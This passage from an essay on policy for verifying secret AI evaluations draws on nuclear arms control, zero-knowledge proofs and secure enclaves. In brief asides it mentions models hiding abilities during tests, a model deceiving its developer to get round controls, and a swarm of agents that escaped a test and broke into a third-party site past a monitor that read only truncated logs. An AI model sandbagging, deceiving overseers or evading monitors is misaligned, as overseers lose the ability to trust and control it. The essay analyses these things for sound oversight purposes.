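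Officials could have given a rough cost for the attack, or the earliest year they expected anyone to use it. Either would have revealed more than what they released, and the cost in particular would have helped a rival decide how much to spend on a search. But they had already told rivals that the search could succeed, so a rounded figure might have revealed little more. It might also have spared other people a rushed upgrade, which Soghoian expects to be more expensive and disruptive than a planned one.

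### How long secrecy lasts

Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". She supports careful disclosure where people need time to repair systems in use, but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

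Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's article in their statement. The Rupture Brief calls it awkward that they used an argument for open-ended research to defend findings they were keeping secret. But the companies were arguing for continued testing, and Goldwasser's distinction allows for withholding a result while people fix the problem.

In the case of DES, IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis from most of the world for about 16 years. Rediscovering it required an unusually good cryptographer to think of the right idea, but a laboratory today may need only a strong enough model and a reason to use it on the problem. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that rediscovery will now happen much sooner.

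Announcing that a weakness exists can lead others to find it sooner, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose five other laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of finding the weakness in any month. The chance that none finds it in six months is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, and the chance that at least one has found it reaches 50 per cent after 2.7 months. If the announcement makes them all search harder and doubles each one's monthly chance to 10 per cent, it reaches 50 per cent after only 1.3 months.

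On these figures, defenders would lose about six weeks because of the announcement. It could still be the right choice, because without a warning most of them would have spent those weeks doing nothing. The actual loss may also have been smaller, because *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had argued in September that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption, and a rival who took this seriously would already have been looking for a way to do it.

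### Helping a rival with safety

Nuclear states have sometimes wanted to share a safety device with an enemy, because an accident or theft on either side could be a disaster for both. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies when the United States managed to share such devices, and argues that much depends on how complex the device is.

One example is the permissive action link, which stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The early ones, from the 1960s, were essentially combination locks. An American official could explain the idea in a public speech without revealing anything about the weapon, and Soviet engineers could use it to build their own locks.

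Later versions were built deep into the warhead, so a useful explanation would have exposed some of the warhead's design. They also required more tacit knowledge, so the engineers would have had to work closely together, giving each side more chances to learn things it shouldn't. When China sought this kind of help in the 1990s, the United States declined.

Countries could cooperate more closely where they had time to build trust. From 1994, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on protecting warheads and nuclear material. They agreed on security rules beforehand and concentrated on procedures and general techniques instead of particular designs. A similar exchange with China began the same year but ended in 1999, amid American accusations of Chinese spying.

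Many lessons from AI evaluations can be shared without leaking the capability being tested. Advising other evaluators to check whether their testers are counting refusals as failures could correct a badly misleading score without revealing how to break into a network. Reporting that the testing software was cutting error messages short is equally safe. A company that discovers why its model hides abilities during tests may find it harder to decide how much to share, because a full explanation could require details of how it trained the model.

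### Negative guidance

In the early 1970s, American officials began helping France indirectly with its nuclear weapons. French scientists would describe what they were working on, and the Americans would tell them only whether they were on the right track. This practice, known as negative guidance, let American officials maintain that they weren't handing over secret information protected by the Atomic Energy Act. Richard Ullman, a Princeton scholar of international relations, revealed it in *The Covert French Connection* (1989), which drew on interviews with officials from both countries.

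The distinction is smaller than it sounds. Suppose the French have eight plausible designs for a component, only one works, and each takes a year to test. Testing them one at a time would take between four and five years on average. If they could ask whether the working design was among the first four, and keep halving the list this way, they would find it after three questions. Twenty such questions can identify one possibility out of about a million.

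The same thing could happen with a secret AI benchmark. A government that tells a developer only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit of information per attempt. But if the developer can change its model and resubmit it every day, it can gradually learn where the threshold is and which changes matter, without seeing a question. The government would have to limit the number of attempts or change the questions between them. A score from 0 to 100 can reveal up to 6.7 bits each time, so officials should allow fewer attempts if they return scores.

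### A judgement passed on as a tool

Anthropic and the NNSA found a way to use secret expertise without revealing it. In 2025 they announced a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

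Anthropic and the NNSA could not share their best test material with each other, because the NNSA's was classified and Anthropic's came from private user conversations. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's results were correct. The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

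These figures are good, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they appear. Together they imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations could still flag none of those 80. In real use, almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is a student or is following the news. Given 100,000 harmless conversations and ten harmful ones, a classifier with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would flag 1,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten harmful ones.

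The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. It flagged some people who were only discussing events in the Middle East. A second system that summarised related conversations together identified these discussions as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

Anthropic received the list of warning signs without the reasoning behind it. It may not know why a given sign is worrying, so it will struggle to extend the list when people find new ways to ask. If the NNSA left something out, every company that uses the list will have the same gap. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would spread a useful safeguard but also make it more likely that they all miss the same thing.

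A classifier can also leak a little, because someone who rewrites a question many times and sees which versions get through gets a kind of negative guidance about the list. But this one judges what a conversation is about, not whether the physics is correct, so a blocked question doesn't confirm that the user has the right answer.

### Combining results from many models

Evaluators can also hide a sensitive result among others. Britain's AI Security Institute did this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 models but did not name the model behind most results. The report showed, for example, that leading models could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. An official planning a country's cyber defences may need to know little more than this trend.

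A developer or a user choosing between models needs much more than an average or a trend. If three models score 20, 20 and 80, their average is 40, which is below a threshold of 50 even though one model is far above it. Readers of a trend also can't tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better elicitation by testers. The institute's later report on two named OpenAI models, which includes the setup error, is much more useful to other evaluators.

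Companies can share more with one another than with the public. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement that lets its member firms, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, exchange information about vulnerabilities in their models or safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A firm that finds a way round a common safeguard can warn the others before criminals find it.

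Sharing within the Forum can preserve the details, but outsiders don't see the individual warnings, so they can't check them or tell whether the firms exchange their most embarrassing failures or only the ones that make nobody look bad. A small developer outside the Forum could have the same vulnerability as a member and never hear about it.

### California's incident reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a company can describe what happened without revealing the details to competitors. From January 2027, the office must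 publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

The law only partly covers evaluations. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count as an incident, but not if it does so during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and these summaries also stay confidential.

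Anonymity will be difficult with so few companies. If only five could plausibly have had a certain incident, a reader needs just log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, of information to identify the right one, and a single detail may be enough. Anybody who followed the news in 2026 would recognise a swarm of agents that escaped from a test and broke into a site for sharing models. To protect the company, the office would have to describe this as something like "unauthorised access to a third party's systems", which would teach other developers almost nothing.

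They would learn far more from the cause, for example that a monitoring program missed the agents' commands because it read only the first part of each log. Publishing the cause needn't identify the company, but it would help an attacker while other developers had the same fault. The office could warn developers privately first and put the cause in its annual summary once they had fixed it. Delay does less harm here than in most fields because companies replace their models within months, though a lesson about one monitoring program may also be out of date by the time the public reads it.

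## Can a result be proved without showing the test or the model?

A pass mark or an average reveals little about the test or the model, but readers have to take the evaluator's word for it. Ideally, a sceptic could become confident that a stated test gave a stated result without learning anything else. Cryptographers call a demonstration that achieves this a zero-knowledge proof. Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced the idea in the 1980s.

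An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the statement it proves. For example, showing that 91 isn't prime by pointing out that it equals 7 × 13 also reveals its factors. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, use marbles to illustrate how to avoid this. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and pouring that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets match in every pair he checks, they probably match in the tenth too, although he doesn't know how many marbles are in it. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same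 number of marbles, but Bob can't tell from a total of 5,312 whether each bag held 12 or 112.

### Checking a warhead

Glaser and Goldston of Princeton and Barak, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, wanted to use this idea in arms control. Treaties between the United States and Russia had limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could tally by counting missiles and bombers. A treaty that covered warheads in storage would need a way to confirm that an object offered for dismantling was a real warhead, without showing inspectors its design. Earlier proposals relied on an "information barrier", a machine that measures the warhead and displays only a green or red light. It is hard to assure both the country that owns the warhead that the machine doesn't leak and the inspectors that nobody has rigged it.

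The three researchers published a way to avoid recording the secret at all in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The host, meaning the country that owns the warhead, fires neutrons through it, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each position. The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. With invented counts, the check at one position works like this:

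1. The two sides agree that a genuine warhead should bring every detector to 1,000.
2. The host knows that 400 neutrons get through a genuine warhead at this position, so it secretly preloads two detectors with 600 counts each.
3. The inspector chooses at random which detector goes behind the reference and which goes behind the test object.
4. The host turns on the neutrons. If the object is genuine, both detectors gain 400 and finish at 1,000.

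Suppose the host has removed some plutonium, so 450 neutrons get through the fake. An honestly preloaded detector would finish at 1,050, which would expose the fake. The host could try to compensate by preloading one detector with only 550, but it can't control where the inspector puts that detector.

| Detector | Preloaded | Total behind the reference | Total behind the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
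| B | 550 | 950 | 1,000 |

If B goes behind the fake, both totals are 1,000 and the fake goes undetected. If the inspector swaps them, both totals are wrong. The host therefore has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, and a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent, of escaping it in all five. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95 per cent.

The inspector learns nothing about a genuine warhead's design because they already knew the total would be 1,000. If the design had let only 300 neutrons through, the host would have preloaded 700 and the inspector would have seen the same total.

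A neutron count that averages 400 typically varies by about √400, or 20, from one measurement to the next. If the preload were always exactly 600, an inspector could work out the secret 400 from the spread of the totals. The host therefore has to let the preload vary too, by about √600, so that the spread of the total is √(400 + 600), or about 32, whatever the design. With that spread, a total of 1,050 at one detector could be chance, so a real inspection would need many detectors or larger counts. In simulations of an earlier version with random preloads, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified weapon core, or its replacement with lead.

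### Experiments without a treaty

A Princeton team later tested the method on real objects in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed alternatives that also identify which isotopes an object contains, and demonstrated one in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017).

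*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes an experiment that used a filter instead of preloaded counts. The filter sits in the beam with the object, so the detector records only the two combined. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), researchers built the whole measuring chain without digital or programmable parts, which leaves nowhere to hide malicious software. They also mention a Chinese study that builds on this approach, so more than one side is interested.

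No arms-control treaty appears to have used any of these methods. One large problem is that they show only that two objects match, so two identical dummies would pass. The 2017 paper calls authenticating the reference warhead an open question, because the answer depends on classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. The 2019 paper suggests that inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a weapon at random, on the reasoning that a country wouldn't keep dummies on its working missiles.

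### Sealing the test in advance

The simplest counterpart for AI is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The evaluator in the invented example could use it as follows:

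1. She puts her 100 break-in tasks, the marking scheme, the threshold of 50 and her forecast of the score into a file, and adds a long random number.
2. She publishes the file's fingerprint before the test.
3. She runs the test and announces the score.
4. Later she shows the file to the public or to a reviewer, who recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it matches.

She needs the random number because some secrets are easy to guess. If the file held only a whole-number forecast from 0 to 100, anyone could calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

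Sealing the threshold in a file before the test takes almost no effort and would show whether someone changed it after seeing the score. An evaluator could still cheat by sealing one file with a threshold of 40 and another with a threshold of 50, then opening whichever suited her, so she should state in advance how many files she is sealing for each test.

She could also fingerprint each task separately and let a reviewer choose ten at random to open, while the other 90 stayed secret. If 29 of the 100 official answers were wrong, the rate that FutureHouse found in part of Humanity's Last Exam, a random ten would include at least one wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. The reviewer would still have to be expert enough to recognise it.

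### A private test on a private model

A commitment shows what the evaluator planned, but not that she ran it. For that she could use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

1. One of them rents the enclave and starts it with software that both have agreed on. Renting it gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privileges.
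2. The chip fingerprints each layer of the software and signs the list with a secret key that comes from numbers built in at the factory.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it expects. The software above the chip's own firmware is public, so anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprints.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
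5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results that both parties approved, and shuts down.

Either party may also want to hide some of its own code, but hidden code could in principle be used to leak the other party's secrets. To prevent this, the enclave can restrict hidden code to an approved list of basic mathematical operations, none of which can send data anywhere.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it in 2024 with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. The trial involved no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. The computers needed 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

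Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge tested a larger public model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as normal use, mostly because it lacked a GPU. It was also about 110 times slower. The researchers expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the cost difference to perhaps five times.

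Google DeepMind went further in a pilot that tested a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with private questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

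Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, but they cite a 2023 paper for this figure rather than a measurement from the pilot. The pilot also ran one of Google's smaller models, Flash-Lite, on a single GPU. The largest models need many GPUs working together, and the report on the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model.

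An enclave still requires trust. Its protection fails if the chip's secret key leaks or the software has a serious flaw. Otherwise, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to break it. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so an evaluator who feared that Google would read her questions relied heavily on the chip manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues note that running the same audit on several makes of chip would make the result more credible but put the secrets at greater risk, because one broken chip would be enough to leak them.

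An enclave might eventually let American officials put classified questions to a company's model without showing the company the questions. Officials would first have to accredit the enclave for classified material, and good encryption alone wouldn't secure that accreditation. For unclassified work, NIST has started collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's material.

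### Proving the answers with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular AI model, and it relies on mathematics rather than a trusted chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, runs the model on a question, and produces a proof that those weights gave that answer. A sceptic can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Software makes the proof by translating the model's calculation into a very large set of equations that all hold only if the developer did the calculation correctly. It then combines the equations into polynomials, which are expressions like 3x² + 2x + 1 but far longer. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, so if the sceptic's software checks a point chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. Random numbers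 mixed into the proof hide the weights, much as the preloaded counts hid the warhead's design.

The proof can hide both the model and the questions from the public, but the developer still has to see the questions to run the model on them. An evaluator who wants to keep her questions from the developer would be better off with an enclave.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. In a talk described in *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, a researcher said that producing them adds more than 1,000 times the work of running the model. At that rate, the proof for a one-hour test would take about six weeks of computing. The researcher also reported a tenfold improvement over the previous best method on GPT-2. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) acknowledge that recent analyses consider the technique impractical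 for the largest models. They argue that this can change, but their paper is about proving how a developer trained a model, not how the model did on a test.

Evaluators could save money by checking only some of the answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes random checks of records that the developer has committed to in advance. Suppose a developer commits to 100 answers, 20 of which it has secretly altered. Asking for proofs of ten chosen at random would catch at least one altered answer about 90 per cent of the time, at a tenth of the cost of proving all 100. Under MIRI's plan, the checks would repeat the work on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs used only if they become the better choice.

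| Method | What a sceptic can confirm | What the sceptic must trust | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody has changed the file since its fingerprint appeared | The hash function | Almost none |
| Secure enclave | The agreed software ran on a particular model and set of questions | The chip and its manufacturer, and the software | Under 5 per cent by the cited estimate; far more without a GPU |
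| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model gave particular answers | The mathematics and the proof software | More than 1,000 times |

### A faithful procedure and a valid test

All three methods can show that someone followed a procedure, but not that the procedure was any good. Suppose the evaluator runs her 100 break-in tasks in an enclave, with software that cuts error messages short, and the model scores 41. The enclave would sign that score, and every check of the signature would succeed. It would also have signed the 63 that a better-equipped team got. The signature would still be valid if some of the official answers were wrong.

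Secrecy on both sides can make such mistakes harder to find. In the framework Trask and colleagues describe, the evaluator receives aggregate scores. An evaluator who sees only a total of 41 can't tell that the model refused 12 tasks it might have been able to do. She could have the enclave count refusals too, but only if she thought of it beforehand. Elicitation also depends on reading what the model did, changing the instructions and trying again. An enclave could certify that she tried every task ten times, which is evidence of effort, but a determined criminal might try a thousand times.

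The signature also doesn't show which model customers are using, unless the designers build that in. Schnabl and colleagues do so by running the public service in an enclave as well. Before answering, the enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the published audit result, and stops if they differ. Each reply then comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score. Some commercial services already offer part of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that lets users verify which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved.

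Matching fingerprints would be awkward for tests of dangerous capabilities, because evaluators often want a version of the model without its safety training. Its fingerprint will differ from that of the version on sale, even when everyone is honest. Schnabl and colleagues had a similar problem because they had to compress Llama to fit it into their enclave. In their design, an enclave compresses the model and signs the fingerprints of both versions, which proves that one came from the other. It doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one.

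These methods help most with repeating a test, one of the five purposes of publication. An enclave's signed record identifies the exact software, model and questions, so a later team with both owners' permission can rerun the test and know that it is the same. The methods can also give outsiders good reason to trust that nobody altered the score, swapped the model or moved the threshold. They detect errors of that kind, including honest mistakes such as attaching a result to the wrong version of a model, but they do not detect bad questions or poor prompts. They do almost nothing to help other teams build on the work or to teach newcomers, because both groups need to see how the evaluator did it.

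Someone still has to read the questions and the logs to find the errors that these methods can't. A human reviewer with full access could do that and then publish the fingerprint of the test they examined. If the enclave's signature carried the same fingerprint, the public would know that the test the reviewer approved produced the score.
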